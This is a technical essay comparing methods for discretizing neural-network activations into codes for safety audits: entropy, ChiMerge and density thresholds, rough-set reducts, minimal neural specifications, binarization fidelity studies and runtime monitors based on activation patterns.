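On neuron a, ChiMerge first merges all the intervals with safe inputs, because their χ² is zero. That leaves two intervals, with nine safe inputs below 0.8 and one unsafe input above it. Their χ² is 10, so ChiMerge keeps the threshold. When a threshold separates two labels perfectly, χ² equals the number of inputs, so adding safe inputs raises χ², while the MDL rule still rejects the threshold.

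The MDL rule is easier to justify statistically. The chi-squared test is unreliable when expected counts are small, and here the expected number of unsafe inputs above 0.8 is only 0.1. Even if neuron a had nothing to do with safety, x10 would have a 1 in 10 chance of being the input with the highest activation. In a layer of 1,000 irrelevant neurons, about 100 would have their highest activation on x10 by chance. An auditor who keeps every such threshold will find many neurons that only seem to detect unsafe behaviour, but an auditor who follows the MDL rule may discard the only neuron that does detect it.

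*Using Discretization for Extending the Set of Predictive Features* (2018) describes D-MIAT, a method that makes this choice explicit. It looks for a range of values that contains enough inputs (its support) and in which a large enough share of inputs have the same label (its confidence). Entropy methods, by contrast, score the whole range of an attribute at once. In one dataset, an entropy method put a single threshold at 0.4158 on an attribute called Ba, while D-MIAT picked out all values above 0.09, which strongly indicated one label. For x10, the range above 0.8 on neuron a has a confidence of 100% and a support of one input. Whether D-MIAT selects it depends on the minimum support, which the auditor has to set.

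### Neurons left with a single interval

A neuron without a threshold gives every input the same symbol, so it contributes nothing to the code. This is common. In *Preserving Informative Content of Condition Attributes in Data Transformations for CRSA* (2025), Stańczyk, Zielosko and Baron applied Fayyad and Irani's method and a related one by Kononenko to text samples from novels. The attributes were the frequencies of twelve two-letter words, such as "of" and "if", and the label was which of two novelists had written the sample. They used one pair of women and one pair of men. Depending on the pair and the method, six or seven of the twelve words received no threshold.

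To fix this, they kept the supervised thresholds where there were any and gave the remaining words between 2 and 10 equal-width bins. The added words were useful. With supervised thresholds alone, each dataset had only one reduct, which contained every word that still had more than one interval. With the extra bins, there were up to 168. When the number of bins was high, the added words often appeared in reducts more frequently than the words the supervised method had kept.

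The entropy method can erase differences that predict behaviour only when neurons are considered together. Suppose that neurons c and d each have an activation of either 0.2 or 0.8, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the network behaves unsafely exactly when the two activations are equal. Half the inputs are unsafe at each value of c, so a threshold on c has zero gain, and so does a threshold on d. The entropy method therefore leaves each neuron with a single interval, although a threshold of 0.5 on each would produce a two-symbol code that determines whether the network behaves unsafely.

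For the women novelists, rescuing attributes with ten bins raised the number of rules from 45 to 4,438 and reduced the average number of samples supporting a rule from 14.8 to 2.3. Many of these rules probably describe chance features of the training texts. Classification accuracy improved in many of the set-ups that Stańczyk and colleagues tried, but not in all. For the men, accuracy dropped severely when rules built from supervised thresholds alone were applied to test data in which the other words had extra bins and all the thresholds came from the test texts.

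The researchers generally got better results when they applied the training thresholds to the test texts. An auditor who recalculates thresholds for every new batch of inputs may likewise get worse results, because the same symbol can then stand for different activations in different batches.

### Choosing thresholds for all neurons together

In the 1990s, Nguyen and Skowron developed a discretization method that considers all attributes at once and would therefore handle neurons c and d correctly. It builds on discernibility, the ability to tell two objects apart, which Pawlak and Skowron (2007) count among the most important relations in rough-set theory. *Applications of Rough sets in Machine Learning and Data Mining* (Nguyen, 2016) lists discretization among the theory's basic methods.

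The method starts with every possible threshold, one between each pair of neighbouring values on each neuron. For every two inputs with different labels, it lists the thresholds that would separate them. Two of the lists for the safety label are:

- x8 and x10: a at 0.8, or b at 0.75, or b at 0.85
- x9 and x10: a at 0.65, or a at 0.8, or b at 0.85

The auditor needs the fewest thresholds that include at least one from every list, which is a Boolean logic problem with "or" inside each list and "and" between lists. For the safety label, either a at 0.8 or b at 0.85 is enough. The method does not favour either, although they may classify a new input differently. Unlike the MDL rule, it also requires no minimum amount of evidence, so it would separate an input labelled unsafe by mistake just as it would a correctly labelled one.

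An auditor can preserve both labels by combining them into one. In the example, the combined label has three values: task 0 and safe (four inputs), task 1 and safe (five inputs), and task 1 and unsafe (x10). Two thresholds then separate these three values, one on b at 0.5 and the other on either a at 0.8 or b at 0.85.

Finding the smallest set of thresholds takes too long for large tables, so programs usually approximate it by repeatedly adding the threshold that separates the most remaining pairs. The combined label produces 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 29 pairs to separate. The program would first choose b at 0.5, which separates 24 of them, or 83%. The five remaining pairs all involve x10, the rare unsafe input. If the auditor stops there to keep the code short, x10 will have the same code as five inputs with different labels.

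### Avoiding dense regions

*SEMTRA* (2026) combines labels with density. It translates a network's activations into estimates of readable attributes, such as whether an animal has stripes, and then chooses the threshold θ on each attribute that minimizes

J(θ) = λH(θ) + (1 − λ)p(θ)

Here H(θ) is the label entropy remaining after the split, and p(θ) is the density of values at the threshold. The method rescales both from 0 to 1 across the candidate thresholds. The weight λ is 0.65 by default. The density term is included for stability, since a threshold in a crowded region gives different symbols to many nearly identical inputs, and a little noise can flip those symbols.

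This works against a rare behaviour in a dense region. Suppose the threshold that best separates the behaviour has the lowest entropy of all the candidates, so H = 0, but lies at the densest point, so p = 1. Its score is 0.35. A threshold at the emptiest point, where p = 0, would be chosen over it whenever 0.65 × H is below 0.35, or H is below about 0.54. The method could therefore give up more than half of the possible improvement in entropy to avoid a dense region.

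*SEMTRA* also requires at least 30 inputs in each interval, so a behaviour with fewer than 30 examples cannot have an interval of its own. Raising λ to 1 removes the density penalty but not this minimum. In the preprint's comparison, rules built from plain entropy thresholds matched the network more often, in 46% of the cases they covered compared with 38%.

### Does the choice change only the level of detail?

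The rules disagree widely even on ten inputs and two neurons:

| Rule | Thresholds on a | Thresholds on b | Inputs that share x10's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | all nine others |
| Two equal-width bins | 0.5 | 0.5 | x7, x8, x9 |
| Two quantile bins | 0.6 | 0.65 | x8 |
| Density dips, narrow smoothing | 0.48, 0.81 | 0.5 | none |
| Entropy with MDL, task label | none | 0.5 | x3, x4, x7, x8, x9 |
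| Entropy with MDL, safety label | none | none | all nine others |
| ChiMerge, safety label | 0.8 | 0.85 | none |
| Boolean reasoning, safety label (one of two solutions) | 0.8 | none | none |

One could argue that these codes differ only in how much detail they keep about the same activations. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) make this argument about a different kind of threshold in *InversionView*. To find what information an activation carries, they collect the inputs whose activations at the same place in the network lie within a distance ε of it, and look for what those inputs have in common. They acknowledge that the answer depends on ε but argue that the different answers are "in alignment" and vary only in granularity.

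An example from a small network that adds three-digit numbers supports this. The inputs that matched one activation for the sum 550 + 737 had less in common as ε increased. With a small ε, all of them had a first number starting with 5 and a second starting with 7. With a larger ε, the order no longer mattered, and with a still larger one, all they had in common was that one of the numbers started with 5.

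Every input within 0.1 of an activation is also within 0.2 of it, so whatever is true of all the inputs in the larger set is also true of all the inputs in the smaller one. Adding a threshold only splits existing classes, so whatever is true of every input in a class stays true of every input in the resulting classes.

Unlike adding a threshold, moving neuron a's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 splits some classes and merges others, so neither description is a more detailed version of the other. An auditor using 0.5 would conclude that no code identifies unsafe behaviour, while one using 0.8 would conclude that code 11 does. Huang and colleagues' argument therefore applies to adding thresholds but not to moving them.

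Using more bins can also erase a difference that fewer bins preserve. Two equal-width bins on neuron a have a threshold at 0.5, while three have thresholds at about 0.37 and 0.63. Inputs x4 and x5, with activations of 0.4 and 0.6, are in different bins when there are two bins but in the same bin when there are three. Four bins have thresholds at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so they separate x4 and x5 again. An auditor who wants comparable results can keep every existing threshold when adding new ones, for example by doubling the number of equal-width bins each time.

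A finer code is not always better, since it may record differences that the network ignores. When Huang and colleagues examined one activation at the plus sign in 982 + 347, the inputs with the most similar activations all had first numbers starting with 98, as if the activation stored those digits. But the activations at that point for all possible inputs lay within 0.0184 of one another, and replacing the activation with its average left the network's output almost unchanged.

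## Which neurons can an audit leave out?

An auditor can shorten a code by using fewer thresholds or by leaving out whole neurons. Some neurons duplicate others, and some record differences that are irrelevant to the label in question. Leaving these out makes the rulebook easier to read, but leaving out the wrong neuron gives the same code to inputs that the auditor needed to tell apart.

*The Discernibility Matrices and Functions* (Skowron and Rauszer, 1992), a chapter of the handbook *Intelligent Decision Support*, describes a way to find which attributes can be removed from a table. A subset of the attributes is a reduct if it produces the same indiscernibility classes as the full set and removing any one of its members would change those classes. A table may have more than one reduct, and some may be smaller than others. The attributes that belong to every reduct form the core.

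A relative reduct preserves less, because it only has to distinguish inputs with different labels and can merge classes that share a label. Skowron and Rauszer's example is a table of 13 situations in a cement kiln, with four readings for each and the action that an experienced stoker took. Three of the four readings are enough to determine the action. A single reading is enough to determine whether the stoker took one particular action.

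### From pairs of inputs to a formula

The construction begins with a discernibility matrix, which lists for each pair of inputs the attributes on which they differ:

cᵢⱼ = {a in A : a(xᵢ) ≠ a(xⱼ)}

To find a relative reduct, an auditor blanks out the entries for pairs with the same label. The auditor must then keep at least one neuron from each remaining entry to tell those pairs apart. The discernibility function is this requirement written as an "and"/"or" formula, like the one for choosing thresholds for all neurons together, but with neurons in place of thresholds.

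The auditor then multiplies out the formula and simplifies it with the absorption law, which reduces "a and (a or b)" to "a". The result is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a prime implicant, a set of variables that guarantees the formula is true when all of them are true, but no longer does so if any variable is removed from the set. Skowron and Rauszer proved that the prime implicants are exactly the reducts.

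In the ten-input example, thresholds of 0.8 on neuron a and 0.5 on neuron b give three codes. Inputs x1, x2, x5 and x6 have code 00; x3, x4, x7, x8 and x9 have code 01; and the unsafe input x10 has code 11. The task label is again 1 when b exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Codes compared | Pairs of inputs | Neurons that differ | Different task labels? | Different safety labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
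| 00 and 01 | 20 | b | yes | no |
| 00 and 11 | 4 | a, b | yes | yes |
| 01 and 11 | 5 | a | no | yes |

The three formulas are short enough to simplify by hand:

- all distinctions: b ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ a = a ∧ b
- task label: b ∧ (a ∨ b) = b
- safety label: (a ∨ b) ∧ a = a

The only reduct for the task label is therefore {b}, and the only one for the safety label is {a}.

### Losing the neuron that marks the unsafe case

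An auditor who shortens the rulebook using the task label keeps b and discards a. The new rulebook outputs 1 if b is on and 0 otherwise, which matches the network's task output on every input. But x10 now has the same code as five safe inputs, and the share of inputs whose code determines the safety label falls from 100% to 40%. Neuron a was the only one that marked the unsafe case, and no test of task fidelity can detect its loss.

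The mistake comes from the last row of the table. The network gives x10 the same task output as x3, x4, x7, x8 and x9, so the construction for the task label leaves out the five pairs that x10 forms with those inputs. These are the only pairs that require neuron a.

A reduct for the task label is also sufficient for safety if inputs with different safety labels always have different task labels, because every pair that matters for safety is then already on the task list. This holds when the unsafe behaviour is itself one of the network's output categories. In other cases, the auditor can combine the two labels into one, as with thresholds, and compute the reduct for the combined label. In this example, that reduct contains both neurons.

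A reduct also cannot recover information that the thresholds removed. With a's threshold at 0.5, the reduct for the safety label contains both neurons, but x10 still has the same code as three safe inputs.

### When the full code already mixes labels

If some codes do not determine the label, the auditor has to decide what a relative reduct should preserve. Skowron and Rauszer's version preserves the positive region, the set of inputs whose code determines their label. The stricter version in *Rough sets and Boolean reasoning* (Pawlak and Skowron, 2007) preserves every input's generalized decision, the set of labels found among inputs with the same code.

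The two versions can differ once there are three labels. Suppose one class contains inputs that make a model behave safely or lie, and another contains inputs that make it behave safely or leak a password. Merging them does not change the positive region, since neither class was in it. But the first class's code ruled out a leak before the merge, and it no longer does. *Towards Scalable Algorithms for Discovering Rough Set Reducts* notes that a reduct may preserve lower approximations, upper approximations or both. A safety auditor usually needs the upper approximations, since they determine which inputs are certainly safe.

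Neither version preserves differences in frequency. Suppose a neuron splits 1,000 inputs into a class of 10 with five unsafe members and a class of 990 with one unsafe member. The generalized decision is {safe, unsafe} in both classes, so the auditor may drop the neuron, even though the chance of unsafe behaviour is 50% in the first class and about 0.1% in the second. To keep this warning sign, the auditor must also require that rough membership stay approximately the same.

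### Searching for a short list

Some of these calculations take little compute. Skowron and Rauszer show that, for a fixed number of attributes, the time needed to build the matrix, find the core or check whether a given set is a reduct grows with the square of the number of inputs. A neuron belongs to the core exactly when it is the only member of some entry, so the auditor can read the core directly from the matrix. Ten thousand inputs make about 50 million pairs, but Pawlak and Skowron note that programs can obtain the necessary information without storing the whole matrix.

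Finding a reduct with the fewest members is much harder. Skowron and Rauszer proved that it is NP-hard by relating it to the hitting-set problem, which is to find the smallest set that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. No known method is fast on every table. Listing all the reducts can also be impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

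Programs therefore usually take the same greedy shortcut as with thresholds, repeatedly adding the neuron that separates the most remaining pairs. This can leave an unnecessary neuron in the list. Suppose an unsafe input has code 000 on neurons p, q and r, and six safe inputs have the codes 101, 101, 011, 011, 100 and 010. Neuron r separates the unsafe input from four of the six safe ones, while p and q each separate it from three, so the program picks r first. It must then add p to separate the input with code 100 and q to separate the one with code 010. But p and q would have separated all six pairs without r.

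A second pass fixes this by deleting each neuron in turn and restoring it only if a distinction disappears. One such pass is enough to reach a reduct. Adding a neuron to a code never merges classes, so a neuron that was indispensable when the program tested it stays indispensable after later deletions. The order of the tests determines which reduct the program finds.

### Why two correct audits may name different neurons

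Pawlak and Skowron give an example with three cars.

| Car | Speed | Colour | Humidity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium | green | high | no |
| 2 | medium | yellow | low | no |
| 3 | high | blue | high | yes |

There are two relative reducts, {speed} and {colour}. One analyst may report that fast cars are dangerous and another that blue cars are, and the table supports both equally. The core is empty because no single attribute is indispensable.

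Audits of a network can disagree in the same way. If the auditor of the ten inputs raises b's threshold to 0.85, x10 has code 11 and all the other inputs have code 00. Either neuron alone then identifies the unsafe input, so one audit may cite a and another b without either being wrong. But their rulebooks would differ on a new input with activations of 0.9 on a and 0.6 on b, which would count as unsafe under the first and safe under the second.

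Redundancy also misleads auditors who score neurons one at a time. Pawlak and Skowron define the significance of an attribute as the relative drop in quality when the auditor removes it:

σ(a) = 1 − γ(A − {a}) / γ(A)

where γ is the quality of approximation. With b's threshold at 0.85, both neurons have a significance of zero for the safety label, because each can stand in for the other. An auditor who removed every neuron with zero significance at once would lose x10 completely. The scores need recalculating after each removal.

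The core may not be the best thing to report, even though every audit would agree on it. Pawlak and Skowron warn that it can be empty and is usually too small to classify new cases well.

### Reducts that survive resampling

Bazan, Skowron and Synak (1994), in *Dynamic reducts as a tool for extracting laws from decisions tables*, propose a way to choose among reducts. They draw many subsamples of the table and look for reducts of the whole table that are also reducts of the subsamples. A strict version requires this in every subsample, and a looser one requires it in at least a chosen share of them. The share of subsamples in which a reduct is still a reduct measures how stable it is.

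A set of neurons that separates the labels in a consistent table also separates them in any part of that table. A reduct can thus fail in a subsample only because one of its neurons is no longer needed there. Stability is therefore a useful check on long reducts in which some neurons separate just one or two odd pairs, but it counts against neurons that mark rare behaviour.

The ten-input example, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, has 252 possible subsamples of five inputs. The task reduct {b} is a reduct in the 246 that contain both task labels, or 98%. The safety reduct {a} is a reduct only in the 126 that contain x10, or 50%. An auditor who required 90% stability would keep b and reject a. Putting x10 in every subsample would raise a's score to 100%, but the auditor could not tell from that score whether a's high activation on x10 was a coincidence.

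### Reducts that allow some loss

An approximate reduct gives up some distinctions in exchange for a shorter code. Pawlak and Skowron describe two ways to measure the loss. An α-reduct must separate at least a share α of the pairs in the matrix. The error of reduct approximation instead compares the quality of the shorter code B with that of the full one:

error = 1 − γ(B) / γ(A)

These measures can give very different impressions. For the combined task and safety label, b alone separates 24 of the 29 pairs, so it is an α-reduct for α = 0.8. But its error of approximation is 60%, because x10 shares its symbol with five safe inputs, which puts all six in a mixed class. The omission looks minor in the pair count because x10 appears in few pairs, while the quality measure counts every input the omission makes uncertain.

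Pawlak and Skowron recommend checking the selection by building a classifier from the attributes in the chosen reducts and testing it on new data. If the classifier does badly, the auditor adds attributes from further approximate reducts.

### Neurons that a proof can do without

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, also discard neurons, but they preserve a mathematical proof. They study ReLU networks with a threshold at zero. To build a pattern for a category, they mark a neuron as on or off if a large share of that category's training inputs agree, such as 99%, and as "either" if not. They then use a program called Marabou to try to prove that the network assigns the category to every input that matches the pattern. If that is too much to prove, a weaker version covers only matching inputs within a set distance of a reference input.

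The basic algorithm, Coarsen, goes through the neurons one by one, changes each to "either" and reruns the proof in Marabou. If the proof fails, Coarsen restores the neuron's old state. Each successful change widens the set of inputs that match the pattern. The final pattern is minimal because changing any other neuron to "either" would make the proof fail. As with reducts, several minimal patterns may exist, and they may differ in size.

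Geng and colleagues tested this on a breast-cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and a digit classifier with four layers of 256.

| Category | Neurons fixed at first | Neurons fixed after Coarsen | Test inputs matched at first | Test inputs matched after Coarsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |
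| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The appendix gives the same pattern sizes for digits 2 and 7 as for digit 0, which looks like a copying error. Some of the retained neurons may be unnecessary, because the program keeps a neuron whenever Marabou returns no answer within five minutes.

Coarsen needed 751 proof attempts for digit 0. A randomized version, which relaxes many neurons at once, needed 33 but kept 532 neurons instead of 480. A third method selects neurons whose state changes under adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. For the first breast-cancer label, it selected 43 neurons, including 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. Geng and colleagues applied this method to VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify the resulting patterns because the network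 is too big for current tools.

Geng and colleagues call a neuron essential if it appears in at least one minimal pattern. The core of a table, by contrast, contains only the attributes that appear in every reduct. If two neurons can replace each other, both may be essential in this sense while neither is in the core.

A reduct is guaranteed to preserve distinctions only among the inputs in its table. A minimal pattern's guarantee covers every input that matches it, including untested ones, but only for the property that was proved. In the ten-input example, the task output is 1 whenever b exceeds 0.5. A proof of this needs b but not a, and it covers x10. Proving robustness for the task label can therefore leave out a, the same neuron that the task reduct discards.

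*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares two ways of checking small circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output when the activations of all other parts are held at fixed values. Holding those activations fixed is a harsher test than leaving a neuron out of a code, which does not change the network. On four image datasets, some circuits were checked only on sampled inputs, while others were proved to match the network, within a tolerance, throughout a region around those inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits checked on sampled inputs matched throughout the region. The proved circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on handwritten digits, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

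Deleting parts of a running network can also mislead an auditor in a way that deleting columns from a table cannot. In a toy network from the same work, one component outputs x₂, two others both output x₁, and the network combines all three with "exclusive or", so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, which makes both look indispensable, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass of deletions is reliable only if adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions under which this holds.

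Under the same condition, Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuits by solving a hitting-set problem much like Skowron and Rauszer's. They collect blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one, and search for the smallest set that contains a member of each group. An entry in a discernibility matrix is also a blocking set, because dropping all of its neurons merges two inputs that the auditor wanted to keep apart. The problem is still NP-hard, but modern solvers can often solve it in practice. In some of their runs, the solver's answer passed verification, which proved that no smaller circuit would work.

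## How much of a network's behaviour survives when its neurons are read as on or off?

How much information a binary code loses in practice depends heavily on the network. In a comparison of 24 image classifiers that all used the same threshold, a simple rule could recover from 0% of one network's outputs to 96% of another's using the codes.

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022, since revised), Hirth and Hanika made this comparison with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They looked only at the last hidden layer, just before the output. Let O be the list of an image's activations at that layer, and W the list of weights that connect the same neurons to one category. The network scores that category as O·W + b, where O·W is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries and b is a constant. The network's answer is the category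 with the highest score.

Hirth and Hanika replaced this calculation with a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns an image to the category whose W is closest to the image's O. On 100,000 test images, the rule agreed with the network more than 93% of the time for 22 of the 24 networks. This is less surprising than it may seem, because the squared distance is

|O − W|² = |O|² + |W|² − 2 O·W

The first term is the same for every category, and the second is usually tiny because weights are much smaller than activations. So the closest category is nearly always the one with the largest O·W.

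They then binarized both lists, writing 1 for every activation or weight above zero and 0 for the rest, and applied the same rule to the codes.

| Network | Activation function | Average activation | Fidelity with exact values | Fidelity with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 94.1 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 1.1 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Xception | ReLU | 3.0 | 97.7% | 22.0% |
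| MobileNetV2 | ReLU | 0.4 | 94.7% | 30.5% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.7 | 94.5% | 55.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.07 | 94.4% | 75.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | −0.04 | 98.5% | 95.7% |

Twelve of the 16 ReLU networks fell below 4%. The eight networks that use Swish kept between 76% and 96%. Swish is similar to ReLU but lets small negative values through.

### Where zero falls in the range

Hirth and Hanika attribute the poor ReLU results to the lack of negative values, which makes it hard to give the symbol 0 a useful meaning. The design of the last layer probably matters too. In most of these networks, each last-layer activation is an average over all positions in the image, so it is zero only if the neuron is off everywhere. Nearly every neuron therefore gets the symbol 1 on nearly every image. If all images had the same code, the nearest-neighbour rule would always choose the category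 with the most positive weights and be right on about one image in 1,000. The two VGG networks do not average this way, and they kept 55% and 57%, more than any other ReLU network.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Hirth and Hanika trained small networks on photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, ten for each combination of activation function and layer size. Here, a threshold at zero divided the ReLU activations roughly in half. With exact values, average fidelity was at least 98% in every setting. With codes, average fidelity was as follows.

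| Activation function | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.5% | 68.3% | 81.5% |
| Swish | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| ReLU | 79.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Tanh | 94.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% |

ReLU networks can thus keep up to 90% of their behaviour at a threshold of zero. The linear networks, which pass on each weighted sum unchanged, lost the most behaviour even though zero split their activations almost exactly in half, so a threshold should not be judged by how evenly it divides the activations.

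Tanh maps every weighted sum to a value between −1 and 1, and large positive or negative sums land near those limits. Many activations are therefore already nearly binary, so recording only their sign discards little. Hirth and Hanika recommend tanh for networks that will later be described in symbols. On their task, tanh and ReLU networks with 512 neurons were equally accurate, at 94.8%. However, an auditor who receives a finished ReLU network can't choose its activation function.

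The 0% scores do not prove that on/off readings of ResNet152V2 are worthless, because a different threshold might work better. Hirth and Hanika tried other thresholds on the fruit networks, including means and each neuron's median, and found that zero worked best. But zero is a poor choice where nearly every activation is positive, and each neuron's median would at least split the images into two equal groups.

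The score also depends on the rule that reads the codes. When Hirth and Hanika compared ResNet152V2's exact activations with the weights by distance, fidelity was 99.9%. When they compared the same activations by angle, it was 31.4%. A low score therefore shows only that one method failed to recover the output. Only the error floor would show how well the best possible rulebook could do.

### A separate code for every category

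Hirth and Hanika also found that in all 24 ImageNet networks, each category had a unique code, made from its binarized weights. They conclude that perfect classification from the codes is theoretically possible, but this does not follow, because an image's code comes from its activations. If images from two categories have the same code, no classifier can use that code to tell them apart, however different the two category codes are.

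Distinct category codes are also easy to get by chance. Ten bits are enough for 1,000 different codes, and these networks have at least 1,024 neurons in the layer. Even with 16 neurons, 131 random codes would all differ about 88% of the time.

Two of five larger fruit classifiers nevertheless failed this easy check. Hirth and Hanika built four of the five from well-known image networks and gave all five a final hidden layer of 16 tanh neurons. The classifier based on Inception-V3 had the same code for one variety of cherry and one of plum, and the one based on EfficientNet-B0 had the same code for two varieties of apple. The codes still had a fidelity of 99.7% and 99.6% respectively.

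The merged pairs barely affect the average because each kind of fruit makes up less than 1% of the images. If the rule always output the same member of a pair, it would get the other one wrong every time, but the average would fall by only about 0.8 percentage points. (The reported losses are even smaller, so either some ties must have been resolved correctly or the network rarely predicted one of the two fruits.) If the pair had been an edible mushroom and a poisonous one, an auditor could not have told from a rulebook with 99.7% fidelity which of them the network had recognized.

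Cherries and plums had quite different codes in the ResNet-50-based classifier, and the Inception-based classifier had a fidelity of 99.9% with exact values, so the confusion did not come from the fruit themselves.

Decision trees worked as rulebooks only when built on the binary codes. Those trees were right 86% to 98% of the time, while trees built on the exact values were right less than 2% of the time. The codes cannot contain more information than the activations they come from, so the trees built on exact values must have failed for some reason other than missing information. One possible reason is that weights and activations have different scales, so a threshold that suits one does not suit the other.

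The codes were still hard to read as a whole. Hirth and Hanika grouped the fruits by the symbols they share and found more than 126,000 groupings for each 16-neuron network they counted. One rule they extracted uses three neurons to predict that a fruit is orange, and it was right only 54% of the time.

### Fifty animals and 54 rules

*SEMTRA* has a stricter requirement for its symbols, since a person should be able to read its rules as statements about animals. The ResNet-101 network turns each photograph into 2,048 activations, which the program compresses before estimating the animal's attributes. The program then keeps 15 attributes and uses its entropy-and-density thresholds to divide each into at most four ranges. Rough-set rules map combinations of these ranges to one of 50 animals.

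The rulebook has 54 rules with about four conditions each. The preprint compares it with a simple linear classifier trained on the same ResNet activations, which identifies the animal correctly in 71.16% of test images. At least one rule applied to 86.40% of the images. The rulebook matched the classifier's answer on 38.29% of those and was correct on 40.73%. The rules conflicted on 13.54% of all test images.

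The rules show how much the symbols merge. One rule for zebras doesn't include stripes. It requires low scores for "hunter", "water" and "small", a fairly high score for "jungle" and a modest one for "yellow". It is right for 87% of the training images it covers. A rule for collies covers 1,675 training images, but only about a fifth of them are collies.

The preprint's worked example also conflicts with its printed thresholds. An image of a zebra with a "jungle" score of 0.26 satisfies the zebra rule, although the rule's stated boundary for that symbol is 0.40. An auditor with only the printed rulebook would give this image a different code.

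### Is the information missing from the network?

The preprint calls the drop from 71% to 41% an "audit tax" and attributes it to the network, whose features supposedly fail to separate the animals that the rules confuse. If so, the boundary region would be a useful finding about the network. The main evidence is a test on artificial data generated from three known rules, which the program recovered well, scoring an average of 0.88 out of 1 across the classes. The preprint concludes that rule-building did not cause the drop, but a method that works with three simple rules on ten clean attributes may still fail with 50 animals and thousands of noisy activations.

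The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence against the claim. The classifier was right on 71.16% of the test images. The rulebook gave an answer for 86.40% of the images and was right on 40.73% of those, which is 35.19% of the whole test set. So on at least 35.97% of the images, the classifier was right and the rulebook was wrong or gave no answer. The rulebook gave no answer on 13.60% of images, so it gave a wrong answer on at least 22.37% that the classifier got right. The ResNet activations contained enough information to identify the animals in those images, and the steps between the activations and the rules lost it.

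Part of the loss probably came from compression, which kept only 29.5% of the variation in the activations. In one of the preprint's comparisons, SEMTRA's attribute estimates had an average error of 0.1076, the same as those of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts attributes first and then uses them to choose the category. That model classified 72.32% of images correctly, so attribute estimates of this quality are good enough to identify most animals if a classifier can use all of them at their exact values. The error in the main results is larger, at 0.1295, so the estimates behind the rulebook may have been worse to begin with.

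The preprint's results also depended on how attributes were chosen. Giving more weight to how accurately the program could estimate an attribute, and less to how strongly the activations influenced it, raised fidelity on covered images from 38% to 48% but lowered coverage from 86% to 77%.

The clearest evidence comes from a comparison that changed only the thresholds. The last column is coverage multiplied by fidelity, which gives the share of all test images on which the rulebook produced an answer that matched the classifier's.

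| Thresholds | Images covered | Conflicts | Fidelity on covered images | Match on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEMTRA*'s own | 86.4% | 13.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| Entropy | 87.1% | 11.3% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Equal frequency | 74.7% | 25.1% | 31.3% | 23.4% |
| Equal width | 58.3% | 41.7% | 47.5% | 27.7% |

Conflicts ranged from 11% to 42% even though the network and the attribute estimates stayed the same. The first two methods used 54 thresholds and the last two used 36, which may explain part of the difference. Fidelity on covered images is a poor way to compare rulebooks. In the table, equal-width thresholds score highest only because their rulebook does not cover four images in ten.

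The decision tree tested in the preprint was right on 41.29% of all images, slightly more than the rulebook's accuracy on only the images for which it gave an answer. The preprint presents the rulebook's missing answers as a strength, since a decision tree always gives an answer, even when a case is unclear. But if the missing answers were mainly on hard cases, the rulebook's accuracy on the rest should have been higher.

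Small errors in the attribute estimates can also change the rulebook's decisions. In the preprint, adding random noise equal to 5% of each attribute's standard deviation changed 16% of the decisions, and 10% noise changed 29%. Coverage hardly changed, so an auditor who tracked only coverage would not have noticed.

In another test, the program had to recognize ten kinds of animal it had not seen in training, using only their attributes. It identified none of the bats when it used the exact estimates, but 37% of them after converting the same estimates into symbols. The preprint concludes from the zero that the ResNet features lack the necessary information. The symbolic version may only have answered "bat" too often, but its result still makes the zero weak evidence that the information was missing.

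Some of the confusion may still come from the network itself. The linear classifier was wrong on 29% of the images and did worse on rarer animals. But the right animal was among its five best guesses 93% of the time, so it often ranked the right animal high even when its first guess was wrong.

### Remembering which patterns are familiar

A monitor needs less information from a binary code than a rulebook does, because it only has to tell whether an input resembles the training data, while a rulebook has to reproduce the network's output. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to this resemblance. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and the classifier assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability of at least 95%.

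Cheng and colleagues' 2018 monitor keeps a separate set of allowed codes for each category, and it can also accept codes that differ from a stored one in a few positions. If up to two positions may differ in a 40-neuron layer, each stored code makes 821 codes acceptable: the code itself, 40 that differ in one position and 780 that differ in two.

They tested this on digits and traffic signs. For traffic signs, they built a monitor only for stop signs, using the quarter of the layer's 84 neurons in which small changes had the largest effect on the output. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages, which for stop signs are consistent with a test on 240 images.

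| Test | Positions that may differ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10,000 images | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Stop signs, 240 images | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
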